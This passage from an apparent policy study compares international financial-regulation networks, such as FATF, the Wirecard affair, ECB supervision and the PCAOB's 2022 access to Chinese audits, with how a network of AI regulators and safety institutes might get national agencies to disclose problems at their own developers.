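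FATF's power also comes from access to markets, although it controls none itself. When it puts a country on the grey list, it announces that the country has weaknesses and has agreed to fix them by a deadline. It does not tell banks to stop doing business there, but banks, for their own reasons, raise the country's risk score and ask more questions about each payment, and some transactions take longer or cost more.

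The most painful reactions often come from correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and process their payments in dollars or euros. A correspondent may earn little from a small country's banks and face a large fine if it handles criminal money. HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. After a listing, a correspondent may decide that the business is not worth the risk. Local banks and importers then complain to their own government, which gives it a reason to pass the laws that FATF wants.

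Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalise terrorist financing, and attributed much of this to pressure from banks. This supports part of Wagman's claim that the system changed behaviour. But the evidence is strongest for the passing of laws, which outsiders can read. A government that wants to leave the list also has a reason to make its enforcement look as good as possible.

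The mechanism works best against countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. FATF has listed some sizeable economies, including its own members Turkey and South Africa, but it has been much more cautious with Russia. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended Russia's membership because the war violated FATF's principles of cooperation. Russia lost its place in FATF's meetings, but it still had to follow the standards and remained a member of FATF's regional sister body for Eurasia.

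Ukraine also asked FATF to blacklist Russia, which would have meant calling on banks everywhere to treat Russian business as high-risk. FATF did not do so then or in the following two years. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that defence and energy deals could suffer if they did not help it avoid a listing. Because FATF decides by consensus, a few reluctant members can block a listing.

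FATF may also have had a technical reason not to blacklist Russia. Its lists are meant to reflect weak controls on dirty money, and its evaluators had given Russia a fairly good report in 2019. On that view, blacklisting Russia over the war would have made a technical tool political. Ukraine replied that Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea, both already on the blacklist, were themselves a financial-crime risk. Both the technical case and the lobbying probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much each did.

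The heaviest financial penalties on Russia came from the United States, the European Union and their allies, not from FATF. In 2022 they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several large banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, which they could do without the consent of China or India. An AI network that wanted to punish the United States or China would face the same problem as FATF, because the accused country and its friends would have a say. A market-access penalty against a major power is more plausible when one country or a small coalition can impose it alone, as the United States threatened to do to gain access to the audits of Chinese companies. Suspension also harms a network that depends on information, since the suspended member stops attending the meetings where others might have questioned it.

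### BaFin and Wirecard

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, faced no threat from a foreign power when it dealt with Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich. Wirecard was a rare German technology success. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank, one of the country's oldest banks, in the DAX index of leading German shares.

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported allegations from inside Wirecard that staff in Singapore had forged and backdated contracts, and the share price plunged. Police in Singapore searched the company's offices the following week. Wirecard denied the allegations and accused the newspaper of working with short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Short sellers profit from bad news, so they have a reason to look for it.

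BaFin's most visible response was to act against investors betting that Wirecard was a fraud. On 18 February it banned investors for two months from opening new short positions in Wirecard or adding to existing ones. German regulators had never before imposed such a ban to protect a single company. BaFin argued that the attacks on Wirecard threatened confidence in the wider market. EU rules required it to ask for an opinion from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national market regulators. ESMA was the body best placed to question the German account of events, but it accepted that account and backed the ban the same day.

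In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation, naming two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers. Many investors took the ban and the complaint as signs that the regulator had looked into the allegations and dismissed them. BaFin had asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts, but German law gave the first stage to a small private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel. The panel assigned very few people to the case and had not finished when Wirecard failed more than a year later.

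The German government was promoting Wirecard at the same time. During a visit to Beijing in September 2019, Angela Merkel, then chancellor, raised the company's plans to enter the Chinese market. The following month the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's business in Dubai and Dublin did not exist. Wirecard hired the accountants KPMG to clear its name, but in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits in question.

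On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that its auditors, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Two banks in the Philippines that supposedly held the money said the documents were false. On 22 June the company admitted that the cash probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

ESMA's review of the affair, published in November 2020, found that BaFin had reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before taking action, that it heightened the risk of political influence. BaFin also did not reliably know which of its employees owned shares in the companies it supervised. BaFin and the private panel had misunderstood each other's roles, and confidentiality rules had kept them from sharing some of what they knew. The panel had not been sceptical enough. The review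 examined how Germany policed company accounts and did not revisit the short-selling ban that ESMA had itself approved. The government replaced BaFin's president in 2021 and later gave the agency direct power to investigate accounts.

BaFin seems to have trusted Wirecard, a prized domestic company, more than the company's critics, and so failed to discover the fraud. No one has shown that the agency knew of the fraud and hid it. That makes the case more troubling for an AI network than a cover-up would be, because the reporting condition assumes that the home agency already has the bad news and must decide whether to share it. An agency that would rather not know can report honestly to its peers and still tell them nothing useful. ESMA's review was frank and led to reforms, but it came five months after the collapse. The useful warnings came earlier, from insiders, journalists and short sellers,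 who did not depend on the German state.

### Delay and reassurance

In July 1995 a trader at the New York branch of Daiwa Bank confessed to his superiors in Osaka that he had lost $1.1 billion over eleven years and hidden the losses. Daiwa told Japan's finance ministry on 8 August, but neither the bank nor the ministry told the Federal Reserve until 18 September. Japan's banks were in poor health and several smaller lenders were failing that summer, so an early announcement could have set off a wider panic.

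The six-week delay did not help Daiwa. American authorities ordered the bank to close its US operations, and it later paid a $340 million fine. But the Federal Reserve had learned of the losses only when Daiwa chose to report them, after the bank had spent weeks concealing them further. Japan and the United States were close allies whose officials had sat together on the Basel Committee for two decades, but the ministry's fear for its own banks outweighed those relationships.

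Icesave shows what can happen when the home agency also lacks the ability to supervise the firm. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki offered this online savings account in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. It did so through branches, and European rules left the Icelandic supervisor mainly responsible for them. Iceland's guarantee fund also had to back the deposits. The British and Dutch supervisors had only limited powers over the branches, although the savers were their citizens.

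After Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, Dutch central bankers complained to a parliamentary inquiry that their Icelandic colleagues had given them false assurances about the bank. By 2008 Iceland's three big banks had assets worth around ten times the country's annual output, and Landsbanki needed foreign deposits because other lenders were pulling out. British officials grew worried during the year and pressed for changes that would have given them more control, but they and the Icelanders were still arguing when the bank collapsed. More than 400,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands lost access to their money.

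In the weeks before the collapse, the Icelandic supervisor had little to gain from candour. If it had told the British and Dutch authorities that Landsbanki might fail, they would have tried to get deposits out or to block new ones, which could have caused the bank to fail. Keeping quiet left a chance that markets would recover in time. After the collapse, the British and Dutch governments compensated savers in their countries and spent years trying to recover the money from Iceland. Icelandic voters twice rejected repayment terms, and in 2013 the court that hears such disputes for Iceland and Norway ruled that the Icelandic state had not been obliged to pay. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the governments' main claims.

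Home agencies sometimes share alarming news in time. When customers began to leave Credit Suisse in the autumn of 2022, Swiss officials worked closely with their American and British counterparts on plans for its failure. The bank had large operations in New York and London, so no plan could have worked without those authorities. When Credit Suisse ran out of options in March 2023, the main foreign supervisors already knew what the Swiss might do, although authorities in some other countries complained that they had been told too little.

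Switzerland needed its peers' help, and they already knew the bank was in trouble. Iceland could expect its peers to make matters worse, and Japan had news that nobody else had yet. All these countries were on good terms, so friendship does not explain the difference in candor.

### Why the euro area moved supervision to Frankfurt

Euro-area members eventually decided that cooperation between national supervisors was not enough. During the debt crisis that began in 2010, weak banks and weak governments weakened each other further, because the banks held large amounts of their own government's debt and the governments had to rescue the banks. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed in principle that their common rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks, but only once the area had a common supervisor. Countries such as Germany did not want to pay for losses that another country's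 supervisor had overlooked.

National supervisors had several reasons to be lenient. Closing a large bank hurts local borrowers and embarrasses the officials who let it get into trouble. A failure may also cost the home government money at once, whereas a delay leaves some chance of recovery and shifts part of the eventual cost to other countries. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) adds that a multinational bank's national supervisors fail to coordinate even when each is competent.

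On 4 November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 of the euro area's largest banks. National authorities kept supervising smaller banks, under the ECB's general oversight. Teams of ECB and national staff now supervise each large bank, and the ECB can grant or withdraw a licence, demand more capital and send inspectors. These powers make it legally much stronger than a regulator peer network.

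Before it took charge of bank supervision, the ECB examined the books of 130 banks with the help of national authorities and outside accountants. It found that the banks had overstated their assets by €48 billion, in figures that national supervisors had accepted. Twenty-five of the banks had too little capital to pass the accompanying stress test, although 12 of those had already raised enough during 2014 to fill the gap. Part of the €48 billion arose because a common definition of a bad loan replaced different national ones, so the total is not a measure of deceit.

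*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used the transfer of some banks to ECB supervision to test whether local supervisors had been softer. Large and small banks lend to different customers, so comparing their capital directly would mislead. The paper instead compared banks that lent to the same firm, where one bank had moved to the ECB and another had stayed with the local supervisor. Large banks often use their own models to estimate how risky a borrower is, and the estimate helps determine how much capital they need. If two banks have lent to the same firm, the firm's health can't explain why their capital requirements diverge.

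Suppose, with illustrative figures, that each bank has lent the firm €100 million and holds €5 million of capital against the loan. After 2014 the first bank, now under the ECB, has to hold €6.5 million and the second has to hold €5.5 million. The effect of the new supervisor is the difference between the two changes:

(6.5 − 5) − (5.5 − 5) = €1 million.

Subtracting the second bank's increase removes anything that affected both banks, such as a recession that made the firm riskier.

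Haselmann and colleagues found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital than banks under local supervisors for exposures to the same firm. Local supervisors had favored larger banks, and the ECB ended that. This is close to a direct measurement of supervisors shielding their own banks, and it comes from countries that share a currency, a parliament and a court.

The change also had drawbacks. *Supranational supervision* also finds that banks' risk models lost information under the central supervisor, and that particularly risky business shifted in response to the tighter treatment of large banks. Calzolari and colleagues expect banks to also turn foreign subsidiaries into branches, or branches into subsidiaries, to attract less scrutiny. Before the system began, Tröger (2013) warned in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism* that it concentrated too much on strong tools for disciplining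 captured national supervisors and too little on those supervisors' incentives. The ECB would still depend on their staff and local knowledge.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measures the difference between local and central supervisors in the United States. Federal and state officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a timetable fixed in advance, so both examine the same bank within a couple of years. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state officials were seeking jobs in the industry. They attributed the state examiners' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and partly to differences in resources.

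That finding matters for AI because officials can be lenient without being corrupt. An official who sincerely wants the local economy to do well may go easy on its banks, and one who wants the country to stay ahead in AI may go easy on its leading developer. Europe's remedy was to give supervision to people who did not answer to the bank's home government. Euro-area countries accepted this because they were about to share the cost of bank failures, whereas strategic rivals in AI are not preparing to share anything comparable.

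### Promises that large members did not keep

Members of the financial networks have been more open about one another's rules than about their own firms. In December 2014 the Basel Committee judged the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades, mainly because of two parts of the rules. The EU let banks treat some loans, including loans to governments, as safer than the standard allowed. It also excused banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) when the customer was an ordinary company, a pension fund or a government.

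China had received the top grade, "compliant", in September 2013, and its regulators had amended several rules during the assessment. The Committee gave this newcomer a better grade than a bloc that included several of its founders, so it did not reserve low grades for outsiders. Despite its bad grade, the EU kept its exemption for derivatives and later widened a discount for loans to small businesses. The grade brought no loss of market access, and European banks liked the rules as they were.

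China's grade also has limits, because it covered only the text of the regulations, and a country can have excellent rules while its banks hide their losses. In May 2019 Chinese regulators took over Baoshang Bank, which had last reported that fewer than 2 per cent of its loans were bad. Companies linked to its main shareholder had borrowed about 156 billion yuan from it and not repaid the money. The Chinese authorities disclosed this themselves, but only after they had seized the bank.

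The FSB has since reviewed whether its members carry out what they agree to. The G20 asked for the review in 2025, and the FSB chose Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former head of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, to lead it. According to an FSB (2025) announcement, the review team also included Mark Branson, who became president of BaFin after the Wirecard affair.

The interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), describes "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Some of the most important gaps were in the largest markets. By the autumn of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had put the last part of Basel III into force, although the Committee had agreed it in 2017 with a deadline of January 2023. Britain had promised to do so from the start of 2027. American regulators had published a proposal in 2023 but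 met fierce opposition, and they had not announced a new timetable. The EU had finished its rules on trading risks but postponed them. China does not appear among the countries with notable gaps.

These delays look much like the pattern that Verdier predicted, in which regulators agree to a standard abroad and then meet resistance from firms at home. A delay in one country can also encourage delays in others. If American banks escape a costly rule, European banks can argue that they should be spared it too. The FSB expects full implementation of Basel III to come nearly 20 years after it began. Members carried out the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis more fully than later ones, and the FSB suggests that the memory of the crisis may have motivated them. The pandemic, which drew regulators' attention elsewhere, may also have contributed to the delays.

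The FSB showed some candour by naming its most powerful members. But it named them for failing to publish or apply rules, which anyone with access to the official journals could have discovered. The team drew on existing reports and did no new monitoring. Its report also stresses that the FSB "fully respects the independence of jurisdictions in deciding when and how" to act on recommendations they have all approved.

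In the foreword to its annual report, the FSB (2026) acknowledged "a slowdown in implementation" and promised to look for the root causes. The second report from the review followed later in 2026 and, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, looks at how the FSB can develop policy in ways that improve implementation. This may well help, since members are more likely to apply a standard that suits their own financial systems, but it would not give the FSB any power over a member that had changed its mind.

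The frank grading continues. *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's John Schindler published that November, reports that China and the EU are among the jurisdictions with a failing grade on public backstops, which are arrangements to provide emergency money while the authorities deal with a failing bank.

### Whether imperfect networks are still worth having

Defenders of the financial networks can accept most of this record and still argue that the networks make the world safer. Banks did respond to the first Basel Accord, and the average capital ratio of large banks in the G10 countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Some banks might have raised capital anyway after the losses of the 1980s, but the deadline gave them a reason to hurry. The FSB's review credits the parts of Basel III already in force with helping to prevent a more severe crisis in 2023,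 when Credit Suisse and several American banks failed. It also concludes that members have largely completed their reforms of the derivatives markets.

Standards without legal force can still be worthwhile. Even rules adopted late and unevenly can make banks safer, and without Basel, countries would probably have set weaker rules of their own. The EU adopted most of Basel III despite its poor grade.

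The reply is less helpful on the question that matters most between rivals, which is whether supervisors will disclose hidden problems at their own firms. Other countries and investors can see capital ratios and new laws, and can respond to them without relying much on the home agency. They could not see Wirecard's missing cash, Daiwa's losses or Landsbanki's true condition, and supervisors' membership of the right networks did not produce a timely warning. An AI network modelled on finance might similarly persuade governments to require safety tests and make developers publish their procedures. On the evidence from banking, it would be much less likely to reveal that a leading developer had failed a test in private.

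The comparison with finance may also make an AI network look more workable than it would be. A bank's losses usually come out eventually, because depositors want their money back or an auditor refuses to sign the accounts. Supervisors know this, yet many have still waited to disclose them. A dangerous capability inside an AI company may not come to light so predictably, and a government that hopes to benefit from it has more reason to keep it quiet than Germany had to protect Wirecard.

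## How the United States gained access to audits of Chinese companies

For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators check the audits of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. It agreed to allow the checks in 2022, when the United States was preparing to remove those companies from its exchanges. This is the closest case in finance to what an AI network would face, because the regulators of two strategic rivals disputed access to information about one side's firms.

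### What the inspectors wanted to see

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The board is a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. Any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept inspections, wherever the firm is based. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

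Its inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's past audits and read the work papers, where the auditors recorded what they checked. If a company claimed to have $100 million in the bank, the papers should show that the auditors asked the bank directly and got an answer. Inspectors can also question the people who did the work, but they do not audit the company again.

The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and most governments reached an agreement with it, but China did not. In 2009 its securities regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), cited national security in issuing rules that kept work papers on the mainland and required Chinese officials to lead any inspection there. The audit file of an oil company or a telephone network may well contain information that a government would want to keep from a rival, and Beijing also objected to foreign officials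 exercising their powers on Chinese soil. But the refusal also shielded companies that had only bad accounts to hide. China lost little by refusing, since its companies went on raising money in New York.

### A decade of talks

The American side began with hopes like Slaughter's for regulators' networks. The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, wrote of "a common objective with Chinese regulators to protect investors" in the board's *Statement on Delegation to China*, which announced talks in Beijing in 2011. The following year, American officials watched their Chinese counterparts inspect an audit firm, and Doty thought the next talks might bring a "major breakthrough", according to China Economic Review's *US sees "breakthrough" in auditing China*. The two sides signed a memorandum on sharing documents in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016. The pilot soon stalled because the board found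 that China was not allowing enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

Meanwhile, in December 2012, the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big international accounting firms for refusing to hand over work papers from companies under investigation. The affiliates replied that Chinese law forbade it. A judge ordered a six-month ban for four of them, but the SEC settled with the four in 2015 for $500,000 each, and the ban never took effect. The PCAOB could also have struck the affiliates off its register, which would have left many Chinese companies without a lawful auditor, but it never did. Chinese officials had good reason to conclude that American regulators would not carry out a threat that also hurt American investors and exchanges.

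These talks gave both sides practice and some draft language, and Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) describes the eventual agreement as built on the earlier arrangements. But the talks did not produce a complete inspection. The regulators knew each other well and said they had the same aim, but China preferred the existing situation to any deal the PCAOB could accept.

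### Luckin Coffee and the delisting law

Luckin Coffee, a chain founded in 2017 to challenge Starbucks in China, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2019. On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short seller, published an anonymous report accusing it of inventing sales. The investigators had sent some 1,500 people to watch Luckin's shops and counted customers in more than 11,000 hours of video. Luckin denied the accusation, but on 2 April it admitted that its chief operating officer and other staff appeared to have fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales in 2019. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in a day.

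Luckin became the standard argument for inspecting Chinese audits, although it is not a very good one. The PCAOB inspects audits after the auditors have signed them, and Luckin's auditors found signs of the fraud while working on the 2019 accounts, which they had not yet signed. As with Wirecard, the earliest public warning came from people who stood to profit from bad news. But the scandal made the lack of access hard to defend in Washington. A bill to delist companies whose auditors the board could not inspect had been pending in the Senate since 2019, and the Senate passed it unanimously less than seven weeks after Luckin's admission.

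The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC lists the companies those firms audit, and it must ban trading in the shares of any company that is on the list for three consecutive years. Neither regulator can waive the ban on the grounds that talks are going well.

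In December 2021 the board found that China was obstructing it and named 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules*. By the end of August 2022 the SEC had identified more than 160 Chinese companies, which could have faced a trading ban in 2024. Davis Polk put the market value of the affected companies at about $1.5 trillion. The list in the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* includes Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com.

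China began to make concessions as soon as the SEC named companies. The SEC confirmed the first five on 30 March 2022. Within days the CSRC proposed to drop its demand that Chinese officials do most of the work in on-site inspections, and that April it started helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed an agreement on inspections, the Statement of Protocol.

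### What the protocol allowed

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three conditions. The board would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. Its staff would see complete work papers and keep what they needed. They could interview anyone who had worked on an audit.

The two governments never published the text of their agreement, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently. The CSRC presented it as a deal between equals, under which each side could inspect in the other's country, according to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022). The Congressional Research Service compared the official statements and found several other differences. The American regulators said they could freely choose which audits to inspect, while the CSRC expected "thorough communications"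 about the planning. The Americans also said they would have direct access to witnesses, while the Chinese said their own officials would obtain and hand over the documents and take part in interviews.

Inspectors could read the most sensitive data, such as information that identifies individuals, without redactions but on a "view only" basis. This let the PCAOB check the whole file and gave China some control over what information inspectors could take away.

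These differences had caused the pilot to fail and could have done the same to the agreement, but this time the PCAOB had to test the agreement before the end of the year and decide whether the access met the law's standard. According to a PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that December, more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits.

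The board had deliberately picked the kinds of audit that China used to withhold, including those of large state-owned companies. It began with five audits and added three as it learned more about the firms' work, including one after a firm made a disclosure on the first day. It also asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether China would meet the deadlines, and China met both.

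About ten Chinese officials joined the American inspectors in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022). Witnesses may speak less freely with an official from their own government in the room. But the PCAOB reported that it had received every document and interview it asked for. On 15 December it withdrew its finding of obstruction, which ended the immediate threat of delisting. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the countdown to any future ban from three years to two.

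### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its reports on the two firms in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong.

| Firm | Audits examined | Audits with serious deficiencies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |

A serious deficiency here means that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion; the company's accounts may still have been accurate. About 40 per cent of all the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 had such deficiencies, but the eight audits are too few for a fair comparison, and the board had picked them partly because they looked risky. The board said that the problems resembled those it had found in its first inspections of firms in other countries.

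In November 2023 the PCAOB announced penalties of $7.9 million against three firms and four individuals. PwC's mainland firm paid $3 million because hundreds of its staff had shared answers to internal tests on American auditing rules, and its Hong Kong firm paid $4 million because more than a thousand of its staff had done the same. The third firm, Shandong Haoxin, had passed off a previous auditor's work as its own. Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, attributed the two PwC cases directly to the 2022 inspections in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm.

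The inspectors therefore revealed problems that Chinese regulators had either missed or not disclosed. The financial networks failed to do this with Wirecard and Daiwa, even though the regulators in those cases were on friendly terms.

However, even inspectors who see every page of an audit file cannot see documents that the company never gave its auditor. Davis Polk expected Chinese companies to help decide whether the information they give their auditors contains state secrets. Inspectors might notice that evidence is missing and mark the audit as deficient, but they could not tell what the evidence would have shown.

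### Access in 2025 and 2026

China has not openly broken the deal. No finding of obstruction was in force in December 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, and the board must consider at least once a year whether to make a new one. The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, but in October 2026 the board's inspectors were working in Shanghai. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, went to watch them and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

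American officials have still become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Some audit work may also escape inspection. In December 2025 the PCAOB penalised an American firm partly for failing to supervise an unregistered Chinese firm properly.

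In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the plan did not pass the Senate. Erica Williams, who had led the board through the first Chinese inspections, left that July at the SEC's request. Early in 2026 the SEC appointed Logothetis and three other new members, and kept only one from the old board.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments more to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let the board inspect more audits with the same staff. In China, it could also weaken the best feature of the 2022 inspections if inspectors who rely on a firm's assessments miss the files the firm least wants them to open.

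### Why China changed its mind

The PCAOB credits the delisting law. It has an interest in pleasing Congress, but the dates support its claim. China had refused access for more than ten years and began to yield within days of the SEC's first confirmed list. China also had other motives. Its economy was struggling in 2022, Luckin had damaged the reputation of honest Chinese companies, and the CSRC wanted foreign investors to come back. These probably made a deal more attractive, but none explains why China accepted terms it had rejected in 2016.

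A simple calculation shows what the law altered. Let L be China's loss if its companies are delisted, p the probability that the United States goes through with it, and K the cost to China of opening the files. China gives access if

pL > K.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 20 and K is 6. When the decision was up to regulators who had backed down before, p might have been 0.1. China's expected loss from refusing would then have been 2, which is less than K, so it refused. The Act might have raised p to 0.7, raising the expected loss to 14, which is more than K.

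K was low enough for this to work because the subject was narrow. The inspectors examined the auditors of companies that had chosen to raise money in America, and China could withdraw a company it thought too sensitive. The five state-owned companies that left just before the signing seem to have been withdrawn for this reason, although inspectors can still examine a company's past audits after it leaves. The "view only" rule reduced K further.

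It also mattered that the heavy penalty applied only to refusing access. Seven of the eight audits were seriously deficient, yet no company lost its listing over the deficiencies, and the fines were tiny compared with $1.5 trillion.

The pressure can fade because the United States cannot stop other markets from taking the companies it expels. Many of the largest Chinese companies now also have listings in Hong Kong, where they could move their trading. In July 2026 Britain announced a two-year relaxation of its audit requirements for Chinese companies that list in London, according to Caixin's *英国将从9月起降低中国公司赴英上市审计要求* (2026). If such alternatives reduced L from 20 to 8, China's expected loss from refusing would be 5.6 even with p at 0.7, slightly less than the cost of access.

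### What could play the part of the New York listing in AI

This history is somewhat encouraging for Trager and colleagues and for Wagman, since a market-access penalty did help a regulator gain access to a rival's files. But the penalty led to inspections by a foreign regulator, the PCAOB, which did not have to rely on the CSRC's candour. It did not make the CSRC more forthcoming about Chinese companies. Repeating the success in AI requires finding something that a leading developer or its government wants from the rival more than it wants secrecy.

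Access to American capital would give the United States leverage over only some Chinese developers. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in New York, but DeepSeek is privately owned, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. China has even less leverage over the leading American developers, which raise little money in China and don't offer their main products to users there.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent. Chinese companies want far more of them than the United States allows. American officials received applications to supply Chinese companies with 3.4 million chips and approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). Many of the approved chips had not shipped by November 2026. The unmet demand for about 2.5 million chips seems to give the United States considerable leverage.

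Still, this bargain would differ because Congress threatened to take away something that Chinese companies already had. The United States already withholds most of the chips, so it has little left to take away and would mainly have to offer more. China would then have to trust that the supply would continue after it opened its laboratories. In return for inspections, the United States would have to accept a stronger competitor, which its chip restrictions are meant to prevent. Chips are also hard to take back, whereas an exchange can end a listing at any time. Selling chips in instalments, or renting out computing power that the supplier can switch off, would preserve more leverage.

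Beijing may not want the chips on those terms. In 2025, partly to build up domestic suppliers, Chinese authorities discouraged their companies from buying processors that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. As Chinese chips improve, the American offer becomes less valuable, much as the option to list in Hong Kong makes a New York listing less valuable.

China can also retaliate now in a way it could not, or did not, over audits. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make chips and many other products. It suspended the controls weeks later under a trade truce in which the United States also made concessions. Because China can retaliate, an American threat to cut off supplies is less believable than the delisting law was. The two governments might still trade concessions, which would suit an agreement that binds both. The audit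 protocol was reciprocal mostly on paper, because hardly any American companies list in China. An AI agreement would have to let Chinese inspectors into American companies as well.

Giving a rival access would also be much more harmful in AI than in auditing. An audit file describes what a company did last year, and an inspector who remembers a page of it gains little. An AI researcher who sees how a rival trains its best model may remember something worth billions of dollars, so a "view only" rule offers less protection. If K were 50 in the example above, a government would keep its files closed even if it were certain to lose 20 by doing so.

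A market-access penalty might work for models that a developer sells abroad. A government could refuse to admit a foreign model until its own experts had tested it and read whichever of the developer's safety-test records they chose. The developer could decline and give up the market, as PetroChina gave up its New York listing. But companies and governments would keep their most secret models out of such a scheme, and the penalty wouldn't affect a model that a developer uses only for its own research, because the developer doesn't need to sell it abroad.

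## Whether national AI agencies would report on their own developers

A network of AI regulators without foreign inspectors would depend on national agencies to report problems at their own developers. Most of those agencies are only a few years old. In 2026, several accidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, gave the first evidence of who reports such problems to whom. The developers were American and the foreign governments were mostly American allies, so being candid was easier than it would be in a network of rivals.

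### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and advises its government on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul six months later, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of institutes. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

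In the founding statement, they said only that they might coordinate research, share information and exchange tests. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the network as more like a gathering of organisations than a single organisation, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They recommended a small secretariat and tiers of membership.

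The members began with joint tests. At the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented results for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A second exercise tested two other models in ten languages. Researchers could download all three models, so no institute had to ask another for access or rely on its account of secret results. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

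China has never been a member. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese universities or individual researchers as associates or observers, because the United States and its allies might refuse to work with the Chinese government. In February 2025 Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad but has no regulatory powers.

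The British and American institutes and their international network then all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new duties included looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models and protecting American companies from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

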